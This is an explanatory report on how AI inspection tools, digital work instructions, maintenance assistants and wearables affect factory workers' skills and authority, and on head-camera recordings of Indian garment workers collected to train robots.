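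*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines whether an AI-written text helps people understand a heatmap, using a circuit board scored from 0 to 100 with a cutoff of 90. The text explains that the colours show where the model found an anomaly, but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is. The study measures how well people feel they understand the heatmap and how much they trust it. Neither measure would show that they inspect boards more accurately, because someone could trust a heatmap more and check the board less.

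The Siemens result is early, but it is good evidence that experienced inspectors made better use of an accurate model when they could see on a heatmap where it had found a difference. It doesn't show that heatmaps generally protect people from a model's mistakes.

### A measuring aid for LEGO inspectors

The Siemens workers tested a screen that researchers had already designed, whereas quality-assurance workers at the toy maker LEGO helped decide what their tool would be. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes the LEGO project as an example of participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition that began with researchers and trade unions in the 1970s.

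The workers measured parts to catch production errors. They rotated between jobs often, so they had little time to learn each task, and some left because of the routine. The designers visited the workplace, interviewed workers and held workshops before choosing any technology. They learned that many errors involved nearly symmetrical parts, which are easy to measure the wrong way round. The idea of using AI to guide the measurements also came from these sessions.

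The designers then showed the workers several ways to display the guidance, including projections, screens and augmented-reality glasses, which add digital images to the wearer's view. The workers rejected the glasses and preferred an ordinary display. Further experiments led to a screen built into the surface of the table. A second, simpler prototype used a single phone or tablet camera on a stand. This setup also suited the software, which recognised parts more easily when they lay still on the table than when somebody held them.

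When a worker put a part on the table, a neural network identified it and worked out which way round it was. Arrows then showed where to measure. The researchers had trained the network on artificial pictures, made by placing computer drawings of the critical parts in different positions against different backgrounds. Workers had less need to consult manuals or supervisors and could plan their measurements more independently.

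Elmqvist and colleagues argue that this did not deskill anyone. LEGO has thousands of parts that look very similar, and no worker could learn to tell them all apart, so the software took over "a lookup rather than a craft". Someone who looks up a part number in a manual is finding an answer somebody else has already written down, so there is little reason to preserve that search for its own sake.

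The argument is convincing for identifying a part but less so for everything else the tool does. A worker who can't learn thousands of parts may still learn the fifty that come up every week, including which way round they go. The arrows also show the worker where to measure. If they only repeat points marked on a drawing, following them is still just looking something up. But an experienced inspector might measure somewhere else because last week's parts were slightly too thick there, and a newcomer who always follows the arrows may never learn to do this. Asking a supervisor wastes time, but it's also one way people learn why a measurement matters.

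The project had no long-term evaluation, so nobody knows whether workers lost any of this knowledge. A fair test would compare people who had used the tool for a year with people who had never used it, as both groups measured familiar parts from drawings alone. Until then, the claim that the tool takes away no skill is a reasonable but untested prediction about part of the job.

The workers' influence also had limits. They helped define the problem and design the physical set-up and the screen, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Labour shortages and production schedules made it hard to get workers' time. Elmqvist and colleagues, many of whom are prominent in participatory design, concede that the democratic scope was shallow. Still, the workers' rejection of the glasses is a clear case of workers changing a product while it was easy to change.

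### Engineers and operators in process plants

Operators had less say at a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant in the Netherlands, both studied in *Process industry disrupted* (Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, 2025). Operators in such plants watch temperatures, pressures and acidity, take samples and respond to alarms. The researchers followed meetings, took video tours and interviewed six employees at each plant between 2019 and 2021. Four of the six companies they approached declined because they found the project too academic or too exploratory.

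At the chemical plant, an academic researcher was developing a model that linked data from different parts of the process, such as mixers and heaters, to predict production outcomes. He asked for operators to attend a meeting about it, but only managers and a senior technologist came from the plant. Staff explained that operators had little access to video calls. The attendees decided that the tool was too immature for operators and should stay with the technologist, who could turn its findings into instructions for the control room.

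The plant manager gave sensible reasons for caution: operators had to be conservative because they were responsible for safety, and nobody who had deliberately raised a temperature wanted a notification about it every half hour. But the decision meant that operators would first encounter the tool as a set of instructions, after other people had decided what it was for.

Some engineers wanted operators to do less. One said that operators at the control panel "shouldn't change anything" unless something stopped or went wrong. Another valued their tinkering because it "gives us a direction to automate". An engineer once proposed automating a list of about twenty checks that a panel operator wrote out himself. The engineers left the list alone because people were attached to it, but the engineer who told the story clearly thought the list was redundant. Vegter and colleagues fear that data tools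 will strengthen engineers' existing power to change operators' work.

A senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant said he was the only one there who still logged in to a data tool the plant had already installed. The tool had once alerted him by email to changing acidity in a tank before the regular monitor showed a problem, and he had fixed it quickly. He also liked using it to compare batches. But he couldn't watch another program for eight hours, and the plant had not put the tool on a large screen where everyone could see it.

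The plant's head of data analytics blamed both the models and the way people used them. Some models gave alarms at the wrong time, and others alerted operators to a process that needed attention but could not show why. She wanted operators to be able to disagree with a model and improve it with their feedback. A colleague said the team used to show operators a finished model and ask for their response, but now started by asking which production problems were hard to identify.

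The study draws on a handful of interviews at two plants, and the chemical plant's tool was not yet in use. It shows how engineers and managers thought about operators while they could still change the tools, but not how the tools eventually affected operators' skill. Automation at the pharmaceutical plant had removed some tiring work, such as counting cells by hand. The senior operator said this left him with more to do, because he still had to install and check the measuring instruments.

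### Practice and the loss of skill

Advice is more likely to preserve workers' skills if they still make difficult judgements themselves and find out whether they were right. The acidity warning, for example, left the operator to investigate the tank and decide what to do. An inspector who approves whatever the software approves gets much less practice. The designers of the human-centred lathe had debated the same concern.

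Even a careful inspector may get too little practice at catching defects the model misses. In the earlier example with one defective board in a thousand, the model passes a defective board once in every 14,000. At ten seconds a board, the inspector gets one chance to catch such a miss in about 39 hours of inspection, a full working week. In that time she also sees about 244 false alarms, which could teach her that the software is too strict.

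*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a trial of a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen-appliance panels on a working line at the Silverline factory. The time to check each unit fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82 per cent less often during inspection. The researchers interpret this as a lower visual workload, and they may well be right, but operators would also look less if they had stopped checking the robot's work. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need to know whether operators still noticed the defects that the robot missed.

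None of these factory studies measured workers' unaided skill before and after a long period with AI. The Siemens experiment lasted one session, and its participants had learned the job over many years, mostly without the software. A newcomer trained with heatmaps from the first day might never acquire the knowledge that made the heatmaps useful to these participants. Vegter and colleagues cite research by Matt Beane, who argues that AI reduces trainees' chances to learn on the job. His research covers fields such as medicine and investment banking, so it is indirect evidence about inspectors.

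As a precaution, the inspector could record her own verdict before she sees the score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* offers some support for this from outside factories, since people who worked on parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern of over-reliance. But the extra step takes time, and a plant that bought the software for speed may soon stop requiring it.

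A cheaper option is to hide the score and heatmap on a small random sample of boards, including some with known defects. Inspectors would get regular practice, and the plant could detect a decline in their unaided accuracy while it still had people who remembered how to do the job. To keep the test from becoming another form of worker surveillance, the plant could report results for the whole group and show each inspector's results only to that inspector.

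## Digital instructions and AI assistants for assembly and maintenance

Assemblers and maintenance technicians have to decide what to do next, and software can support them in two ways. It can show each step in turn and check that the worker has done it, or it can respond to a worker's question by finding the right page of a manual or the record of a similar fault, leaving the diagnosis to the worker. Both kinds of support can run on the same tablet or headset and use the same documents.

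Step-by-step guidance usually takes the form of digital work instructions. An engineer divides a job into steps and adds a picture and a check to each. The worker sees the current step on a screen, or a light comes on at the bin that holds the next part. Wearables such as data glasses, smartwatches and gloves with a built-in scanner can deliver the same information and leave both hands free. To check the work, the system waits for a signal, such as the scan of a part or the torque reading from a power screwdriver, and shows the next step only if the signal is right. The system records the time of each signal, so the plant also gets a record of each worker's pace.

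Suppose a packing machine stops with an alarm for low air pressure. Step guidance shows the technician instructions to close a valve, replace the filter and restart. With an assistant, she can instead ask what has caused this alarm before. The assistant lists a few earlier cases and a pressure reading that would distinguish between them, and she takes the reading and decides which cause applies. Either method may get the machine running in ten minutes, but the technician diagnoses the fault only when she uses the assistant.

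The kind of system a plant has depends on more than the screen. If an assistant answers every question with a list of actions and technicians get into trouble for departing from it, they are back to following instructions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) illustrates this with two firms that buy the same AI, though they are not case evidence. In one, supervisors receive the recommendations and pass instructions down, while in the other, operators see the reasons and may overrule the software. Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers on AI and work found only 14 that dealt with who has the authority to decide.

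### How an assistant finds an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue a text plausibly. That training text probably did not include a particular plant's maintenance log, so developers usually combine the model with a search of the plant's documents. Software first cuts the manuals, logs and workers' notes into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a technician asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. The language model receives the question, these passages and perhaps the latest sensor readings, and writes an answer, ideally with a link to each passage it used.

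Errors can enter at every stage. The search may return a page for an older version of the machine because the wording is almost identical. If the passages leave something out, the model may invent a plausible figure. A link to the source helps the technician catch both mistakes if she has time to open it.

Errors in the records are harder to catch, because the link leads to a genuine entry. Suppose the log for the packing machine has 20 entries for the pressure alarm. Of these, 16 record a new filter and four record a new regulator, the valve that controls the pressure. An assistant that counts entries would give the filter as the cause in 80 per cent of cases. But a new filter can restore the pressure for a few days even when the regulator is failing. If technicians changed the filter twice before each of the four regulator repairs, eight of the 16 filter changes fixed nothing. The log then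 covers only 12 separate faults, and the filter caused eight of them, or 67 per cent. An experienced technician knows that an alarm soon after a filter change points to the regulator. The assistant can use this rule only if somebody wrote it down, or if its designers linked repeat visits for the same fault.

Many factory records are worse than this. Alam, Lentsch and colleagues, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), interviewed engineers, manufacturers, technology executives and entrepreneurs for a 2024 paper also called *From Automation to Augmentation*. They noted that many firms still recorded stoppages by hand, often on a whiteboard, and that workers busy with production did this poorly.

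Interviewees mostly wanted help finding information. An expert at one of the ten largest car makers described searching a 60-page document for the radius of a part and would have preferred to ask a question. Another use was getting first guesses about suitable manufacturing processes while an engineer was still designing the part. The car maker expected trouble getting data to train such tools, because firms keep even their most ordinary parts confidential. Designers at the shoe company New Balance had plenty of data but complained that image generators produced drawings nobody could build.

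Alam and colleagues proposed assistants that would combine documents and sensor data with engineering simulations and the knowledge of experienced workers. They hoped these would let less-skilled workers do more expert work and keep older workers' knowledge available after they retire. They recommended involving operators in development, but the interviews they quote are with designers, engineers and other experts, and they don't say how many people they spoke to. The paper is therefore better evidence of what such people wanted to build than of what would help on the line. They also judged the chatbots of the time too unreliable for manufacturing. That judgment is now out of date, but even better models can't retrieve observations that nobody recorded.

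### Wearables in German workplaces

The best account of how firms have used wearables comes from Germany. For *Die Vermessung der Arbeitswelt* ("The Measurement of the World of Work"), Krzywdzinski, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) carried out 16 case studies, which included 48 interviews with 83 people, and surveyed more than 1,000 employees. They found both kinds of use, and a firm's choice between them depended heavily on the type of work.

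In logistics, firms mostly gave wearables to workers who collect goods for orders. The devices guided them through the job and left them less to decide, especially where the firm had moved straight from paper lists. Most of these workers still liked the devices. They made fewer mistakes and no longer had to hold a scanner while they worked. This mattered because they were under severe time pressure and every mistake slowed them down further. Krzywdzinski and colleagues are right to add that this doesn't make the design human-centred, since people may welcome a tool for making a bad job more bearable.

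The four manufacturing cases went differently. A smartwatch could alert a machine operator to a problem, so she could do other work instead of waiting beside the machine. Skilled workers took on wider responsibilities, and some needed more training. The firms reported efficiency gains and no job losses, but three of the four projects were still pilots. At one plant, managers had promised to use the saved time for improvements, and a member of the works council, the employees' elected body, said they would have to wait and see. The danger is that workers who can leave their machines will soon be given more machines to look after.

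One works council member opposed using data glasses to put lower-paid workers on skilled maintenance jobs, as some firms might hope to do. He said an electrician's helper who pulls cables should not work on highly automated equipment, even with data glasses, because pressing the wrong button at the wrong time could be disastrous.

Krzywdzinski, Evers and Gerber (2024) analysed the same interviews in *Control and flexibility* and linked the difference to costs. In labour-intensive work, firms mostly used wearables to standardise tasks and reduce their content. In capital-intensive work, the devices more often required additional skill, at the risk of making the job more intense. This makes economic sense, because an idle machine can cost far more than the wages of the person who restarts it. But order picking was already simple work and machine maintenance already skilled, so the devices may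 have reinforced a division of labour more than they created one.

Vendors also made some choices before any plant bought the product. Evers, Krzywdzinski and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Designing wearables for use in the workplace*, found that developers tended to regard workers as potential sources of error and paid little attention to how a plant organises its work. A developer with this view will naturally build a system that checks each step. *Die Vermessung der Arbeitswelt* describes many of these developers as start-ups founded by engineers and computer scientists, who concentrated on optimising single workstations.

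When a system fixes the steps of a task, it also matters who improves them. Under lean production, the manufacturing approach Toyota made famous, work follows strict standards, but shop-floor teams are supposed to suggest better ones. *Von Lean Production zur Industrie 4.0* argues that digital assistance in practice continues the standardisation but neglects the teamwork and shop-floor improvement. The Chinese phone workers who hid their better methods from managers would have found it harder to use those methods with a device that waited for the official next step.

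### Operators and foremen in Dutch factories

In *Jobs and Skills of Production Workers at Manufacturing SMEs*, Nijland, Trotta and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven experts and twelve managers and production workers at six small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers. These firms mainly used robots and AI to automate tasks such as laser cutting, loading pallets and scheduling orders. Only one had digital work instructions, and none used augmented or virtual reality.

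Two jobs had emerged. Machine operators, the larger group, had little variety, few difficult problems and little feedback from the work itself. A few "foreman-production workers" programmed the machines and dealt with failures, which had previously been part of the operators' job. If a foreman could not solve a problem, the firm phoned the machine's manufacturer. Interviewees attributed this arrangement to a shortage of people who could program and find faults. But the arrangement also helps to maintain the shortage, because operators who hand over every fault don't get the practice they would need to become foremen.

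The study is weaker evidence on what caused the split, because Nijland and colleagues recorded how people perceived their jobs and did not compare the same jobs before and after the machines arrived. One production worker thought his tasks were much the same as ten years earlier, only faster. The researchers also found it hard to discuss work design with machine operators, the group that seemed to have lost the most.

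A fault-finding assistant could strengthen or weaken this division of labour. If only the foremen can use it, they will handle faults faster and operators will see even fewer of them. If operators can use it and have permission to act on what they find, they could start with simple faults and move on to harder ones. A small firm can change who has a login in an afternoon, but training operators who have not handled a fault for years would take much longer.

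### Faster work and shallower learning

People can perform much better with a tool while the skill they keep without it stays flat or falls. Most evidence on language-model assistants is about performance with the tool. For instance, Espinal Maya cites research in which generative AI made customer-support staff 14 per cent more productive on average, and novices 34 per cent more productive, while they were using it.

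Digital guidance appeals to firms because a novice can start work almost at once, but its disadvantage may appear later. *Learning via assistance systems in industrial manufacturing* (Wotschack, Vladova and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Mark and colleagues that compared a digital assistance system with paper instructions. People with the digital system worked faster at first. After a few cycles, those with paper overtook them because they had found better ways to do the job, which the digital system was too rigid to let its users do.

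A made-up example shows why a firm might still prefer the digital system. Suppose a novice guided by the system takes six minutes per unit. A novice with paper instructions takes ten minutes for the first unit, and each later unit takes her half a minute less than the one before, until she reaches five minutes. She matches the guided worker's pace on the ninth unit, but by then she has taken 72 minutes and the guided worker 54. She doesn't make up the lost time until the 28th unit. For a simple product, that takes less than three hours. For a job with hundreds of variants it could take months, and a firm whose workers leave within weeks would never see the benefit of paper.

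Guidance can then strengthen the conditions that made it attractive. If a newcomer is nearly as productive as somebody with five years' experience, the firm has less reason to pay for experience. More of its experienced workers leave, and the firm needs guidance even more. Espinal Maya models a similar process, in which a firm can get stuck in an "automation trap" because poor job design and a lack of skill reinforce each other. This is a theoretical result, but it shows how a choice could become hard to reverse inside one factory, even if the software is easy to change.

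Wotschack and colleagues tested whether guidance works better when combined with an explanation of the whole process. They had 59 students make artificial knee joints in a simulated factory for 90 minutes. Everyone practised with an assistance system three times and then worked without it. Before starting, 35 of the students also had a ten-minute introduction to the whole process. They made 8.8 parts on average, compared with 8.3 for the others, but their errors were slightly larger. These small differences don't justify the article's summary, which reports higher productivity, quality and satisfaction.

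The averages may understate the benefit, since women made more parts than men in this experiment but made up only 20 per cent of the group that received the introduction, compared with 46 per cent of the other group. The article also reports that the introduction helped the most productive students and slowed the least productive ones. But the researchers sorted students by the number of parts they made in the same experiment. The introduction could have moved some students between categories, so comparisons within a category can't isolate its effect.

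This experiment did include work without the tool, but only minutes after the training, and it had no group that learned without guidance. *Die Vermessung der Arbeitswelt* describes a car-plant pilot that addresses the question more directly. Trainees learned assembly from data glasses that displayed the same content as the usual paper sheets. They liked the glasses, but tests suggested that they learned less. Krzywdzinski and colleagues compare this to following a car's navigation system. With paper, trainees have to look away from the work, remember the step and turn back, and this small effort may fix the step in their memory.

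The same study reports better experiences with training that let people practise. A transport company simulated trains in virtual reality so that it did not have to take real ones out of service. Trainees worked through complex situations in the simulation, whereas the glasses at the car plant only displayed a worksheet closer to the wearer's eyes.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year at a cancer-care provider that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment. That was long enough to see effects that a 90-minute experiment would miss. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after some months a specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study measured the gain in speed, but its evidence for the loss of skill comes mainly from what staff said and did while using the system.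 It also cites research in which endoscopists became worse at working without AI. Machine operators do different work from doctors, but the mechanism the study describes, approving an answer instead of working one out, doesn't depend on the profession.

Software could withdraw guidance as people learn. For example, it could show every step in the first week, then only the steps a worker has got wrong, and finally nothing unless she asks. This would keep most of the early gain in speed and give her practice. It would require the vendor to offer this setting and the plant to accept a few slower weeks.

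### What workers report, and what they are asked to give

Workers' accounts show how these systems feel to the people who use them. *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (Countryman, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2026) reports on video diaries that 85 frontline workers in Australia, Britain and the United States kept during a seven-week study. The consultancy Accenture, where all four authors work, ran the study and has not published it in full. Accenture advises manufacturers on such projects, so it benefits if executives conclude that they need help with training. It also chose which workers to quote.

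More than three-quarters of the participants were dissatisfied with their training, and many didn't know whether they would have a place in the future factory. One line worker said that "it's not always clear what decisions we're still responsible for". Another struggled to trust systems that were sometimes unreliable. An operations manager said that when AI tools fall short on the floor, "We feel like we're the problem." The line worker's complaint is about authority more than training. If nobody has told a worker when she may overrule the software, her safest choice is to follow it, even when she thinks it is wrong.

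Countryman and colleagues also describe factories where they think AI has worked well. At a food-processing plant that wasted nearly twice as much as the industry average, operators helped design a dashboard that recommends the next adjustment. Yield improved within weeks, though the article gives no figure. At Ford, supervisors tracked how often operators confirmed or corrected the advice of an inspection tool. The article recommends such measures over counting hours of training, and they are more informative. But they all measure people working with the tool switched on, so managers who relied on them might not notice workers losing the ability to do the job without it.

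A third company, which makes consumer goods, recorded the small adjustments that operators made when turning powder into granules and built them into software that predicts quality and recommends settings. The operators moved from tuning the process towards monitoring it. Other teams could now use the best operators' judgement, as Alam and colleagues had hoped, but those operators also became easier to replace, whether or not the company intended this.

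Participants in the diaries feared that the more they worked with AI, the more likely they were to lose their jobs. This fear gives experienced workers a good reason to keep their notes short, just as the machinists withheld their scrap figures, and an assistant built on short notes will work poorly. Involving workers in the design may help, as it seems to have done at the food plant. But an operator can't take back her knowledge of an adjustment once she has explained it, so she is in the strongest position to ask for training, pay or job security before she shares it.

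## Head cameras in Indian factories and robots trained on the recordings

A head-mounted camera can record how people work without their having to explain it. In April 2026 a video of Indian garment workers sewing with small cameras strapped to their heads spread online, and news channels asked whether the workers were training their own replacements. The industry calls such recordings egocentric data, meaning first-person video, usually from a head-mounted camera, that shows a worker's hands. The OECD's *Viral Videos of Indian Factory Workers Wearing Cameras Spark AI Automation Fears* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, records the alarm about jobs and consent. The early reports did not establish where the factory was or who had supplied the cameras.

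### The trial at two garment factories

Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* identified the factory as a unit of Pearl Global Industries in Gurugram, near Delhi. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a start-up that two teenagers from Maharashtra had founded in January. Build AI, an American start-up whose founders were 19 and 21, bought Egolab in March.

Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that two executives from another firm handed out the devices in the first week of April. The executives said they wanted to find out what people did during their shifts and for how long. The workers didn't believe this, because the factory already had cameras.

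The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which openDemocracy first published, adds interviews with 20 workers at Pearl Global and at Pearl Apparel, an unrelated company with a similar name. A supervisor at Pearl Global told one tailor that the recordings were for "training", without saying whose. Human-resources staff at Pearl Apparel said clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, so everyone's pay would rise.

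The tailors at Pearl Apparel suspected that the real reason for the cameras was AI. One of them, whom the article calls Ankush Yadav, pried open the cameras with his friends, took out the memory cards and read them on their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands and their work, with audio of everything they had said. They could not tell from the clips where the recordings would go.

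Egolab claims in its documents that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The clips don't disprove this, since the company could process them later. But whoever collected the cards each evening had recordings of the workers' conversations. At Pearl Global, somebody also noted each device's serial number next to the identity number of the worker who wore it, so the raw footage could be traced to individual workers.

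Egolab also claims that it recruits between 100 and 1,000 "volunteers" in each factory and that they can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, answered that the company had taken consent "in our own way" and did not elaborate. A Pearl Apparel worker whose headset hurt her said that her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. The strongest support for the workers' account comes from a human-resources manager at Pearl Apparel, who said that senior management had not told the department what the cameras were for. Without knowing the purpose, the department could not have obtained the workers' informed consent.

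Workers at both factories received a carton of mango drink as compensation. Egolab offered manufacturers free efficiency reports in exchange for access to their workers. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarises a Guardian investigation from June and reports that participating factories were paid while workers got nothing extra. Neither Pearl company answered reporters' questions, so it is unclear whether they received money too.

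The two main accounts differ on working conditions. Scroll's interviewees at Pearl Global described 12-hour shifts and monthly pay of 20,000 to 30,000 rupees. The India Forum reports eight-hour shifts with a little overtime, and pay of 15,108 rupees that rose to 18,500 in April. Differences in overtime may explain some of this gap. Both accounts report that nobody told the workers about the robots.

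Many workers resisted without openly refusing to take part. They complained that the batteries heated up near their temples, switched the cameras off, or took them off to go to the toilet and didn't put them back on. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that "not even one worker wore it all eight hours". In April, strikes over pay and conditions spread through the region, and workers at Pearl Global stopped work twice before the company agreed to raise wages in line with a new minimum. The recording resumed for a day or two and then ended at both factories, about two weeks after it had begun. The workers' resistance spoiled some of the footage, but it may not have ended the trial, because the executives had told people at Pearl Global from the start that they would wear the cameras for only a week.

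### Where such footage goes

Neither Scroll nor The India Forum traced the Pearl footage to a robot maker. Egolab named Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI among the companies it supplied, but this is a sales claim by a firm that was a few months old. In December 2025, Build AI published 100,000 hours of egocentric data on Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and datasets. That release can't include the Pearl recordings because the trial came later, but similar footage could be published the same way. Anyone could download the data, and Build AI has no practical way to recall the copies.

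Demand for these recordings is growing fast. According to Business Today's *India's new AI export could be human motion data* (2026), the staffing company Instawork estimates that the industry collected about 100,000 hours of robot training data in 2024 and a million in 2025. Egolab's stated goal was 100 million hours. A thousand workers who each recorded eight hours a day would produce two million hours in 250 working days, so fifty factories of that size could reach the goal in a year.

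The practice continued after the April controversy. In July, DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reported that thousands of factory workers were involved. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. She was wearing a camera for the third time, and she learned from NPR's reporter that the footage would train robots.

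Data firms can also get this data by paying people to demonstrate tasks or wear cameras, instead of recording workers at their jobs without telling them why. The Denver Gazette's *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human* follows a 28-year-old employee of a data start-up who folds hand towels hundreds of times, following a set list of hand movements. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) describes stallholders whom Instawork paid to wear cameras while they worked. Some complained that the pay kept changing, but a shop owner can take the camera off without a supervisor ordering him to put it back on. These alternatives were workable, though hired demonstrators cost more and a person folding towels at a desk provides less variety than a real production line.

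### The government's response

The Indian government's reported inquiries concern workers outside factories. The OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports from May, describes an IT ministry investigation into consent and privacy at Human Archive, a start-up that put camera headsets on gig workers. Business Standard (2026) reported that the ministry was also looking into Pronto, a household-services company that had recorded its workers in customers' homes. Pronto said the pilot reached only 0.1 per cent of customers and required their consent.

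The Human Rights Research Center said the examination of Pronto was still under way in late August. It also said the privacy rules protected the customer but largely left out the domestic worker wearing the camera. None of these reports mentions a finding or penalty, or any inquiry into Egolab or the two Pearl companies.

Egolab claimed in April 2026 that its collection complies with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, but most of the law's privacy provisions, particularly those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027. Even then, they may not cover all of the recordings. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, told Scroll that egocentric data isn't personal data because nobody can match a particular hand to a particular harm. Her argument applies better to a finished dataset with the faces and voices removed than to the memory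 cards at Pearl Global, which came with a list of who had worn which camera.

The ministry's later announcements were mainly about how to use data. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports that on 31 October the ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training. IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (4 December 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, urged Indian companies to build their own robotics products instead of contributing to innovation led elsewhere. He was concerned with which country profits from the data, but a garment worker who gets a carton of juice for her footage is no better off if the company that uses it is Indian instead of American.

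### From a recording to a robot's movements

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce actions shown in human demonstrations. To learn from video, the software first has to estimate how the hands moved. Like fixed-camera systems, it uses pose estimation, but it tracks the joints of each hand in three dimensions. Because a head camera moves with its wearer, a hand resting on the table seems to drift left when she turns her head to the right. The software therefore has to estimate the camera's movement and subtract it.

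People or another program then divide the video into actions and label them, for example "line up the edges" or "feed the cloth under the needle". These labels let a model connect an instruction with a movement. The developers also have to convert the worker's hand movements into ones the robot can make. With a two-fingered gripper, the distance between the worker's thumb and forefinger can set the gap between the robot's fingers, but this discards the movements of her other three fingers.

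The result is a long list of pairs. Each pair contains an observation o, which is what the camera saw together with the instruction, and an action a, which is how the hand moved next. The model predicts an action from each observation. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, written together as θ, so that its predictions get closer to what the worker did. In the simplest version, it minimises the average squared error:

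L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of pairs, and f_θ(oᵢ) is the action the model predicts for observation i. If a worker pushed the cloth forward 3 cm and the model predicts 2 cm, the pair adds 1 to the sum. A prediction of 0 cm would add 9, so training corrects large mistakes first.

This objective can produce behaviour that no worker would show. Suppose half the workers steer the cloth 4 cm to the left of a pin and the other half steer it 4 cm to the right. A model that can't tell which way a worker will go gets the lowest average error by predicting an offset of zero, which sends the cloth into the pin. Many newer methods avoid this by learning the range of actions people take and picking one of them. The objective also scores the model on how closely it matches the workers, whether or not they sewed a good seam, so the model learns their bad habits along with their skill.

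Small mistakes can also build up. If the robot's hand drifts by a centimetre, the camera shows a scene slightly different from any in the recordings, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. A robot with a 1 per cent chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from would complete a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time. Footage of people noticing and fixing their mistakes is therefore useful, and real production may supply more of it than a careful demonstration.

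Developers want huge amounts of video so that the robot can handle scenes it wasn't trained on. Record-playback repeated one machinist's path exactly, whereas a model trained by imitation combines many people's movements to produce one for a piece of cloth that lies a little differently from any in the recordings. Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, told Scroll that a robot works better when its developers can feed a wider variety of processes and scenes into the system.

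### What the camera can't record

Video shows where the fingers are but gives only indirect clues about how hard they press. A worker at Objectways, a company in Karur that records and sells such data, told NPR that a robot that has learned to grip the steel plates common in India could smash a ceramic one by using the same pressure. A tailor feels the tension in the cloth and adjusts her pull, but on video two pulls of different strength can look almost identical until the fabric puckers.

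Other kinds of demonstration avoid some of these problems. Controlling a robot remotely records the robot's own commands and sensor readings. At Objectways, young men wearing head cameras hold robot claws and screw bottle lids off and on about a hundred times, with dozens of different bottles. Their movements already fit the robot's hand, and a claw with sensors could also measure force. The India Forum calls such methods the current gold standard but says they are expensive and hard to expand.

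Simulation is cheaper, but according to Jigar Kumar Patel, a machine-learning engineer, simulated objects don't yet reproduce the weight and give of real ones accurately enough. A developer can train a model first on a large amount of human video, for variety, and then on fewer demonstrations with the robot itself. Head-camera footage can therefore be useful even though no robot could learn to sew from it alone.

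It is much less clear how well the skills transfer in practice. In July, The India Forum described robots as good at tasks such as welding and spray-painting but still struggling with stitching. None of the reports on the Indian recordings identifies a robot that learned a factory job from them. That is weak evidence about the next few years, because the amount of data is growing quickly. But the claim that these workers are training their replacements describes what the data firms hope to sell, and nobody has yet shown that a robot trained this way can make a garment.

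### One recording, three uses

A factory could use the same footage to teach new workers, rate current ones or help build a robot that does their job, but each use requires different things from the recording.

| Use | Footage needed | Does it need to identify the worker? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching new workers | A few clear clips of good technique | No | Trainees |
| Scoring present workers | Whole shifts, including pauses | Yes, for individual scores | Managers |
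| Training robots | Many hours from many people | No | Robot developers and later buyers |

The length of the recordings at the Pearl factories was a sign that teaching wasn't their main purpose, since a trainer doesn't need eight hours of somebody's conversation to show newcomers how to set a sleeve. Yet the human-resources manager at Pearl Apparel said that staff had told workers the footage would train future employees. The word "training" added to the confusion because it can refer to either people or robots.

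Egolab's efficiency reports covered the second use. A sample obtained by Scroll compared the "best worker" with the "worst worker" and put average idle time at 2.2 hours a day, at an estimated cost to the factory of 33,000 rupees a day. It also recorded that people from other stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2 and 3.30 pm. A manager could identify the wearer from the list of serial numbers. The executives who told workers at Pearl Global that the cameras would measure their time may have told the truth, but they left out the use that Egolab was selling to AI companies.

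The sample report has the same weakness as the rankings from fixed cameras, because it counts the minutes when hands are still but doesn't show why. It was also sales material, so it doesn't prove that either Pearl company received scores for its own workers. However, a manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management had complained that productivity analysis would be impossible if people kept taking the cameras off.

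Most of the choices that separate these uses are made before the recording or soon after it. If workers consent only to teaching, and the factory deletes everything except the clips it needs, nobody can later score a shift or sell the footage. If the factory keeps whole shifts, a new manager or owner can still do either. A ban on resale helps only if somebody can enforce it. The workers at the Pearl factories couldn't have done so, because they had no part in the agreement between Egolab and their employer and had never seen its terms.

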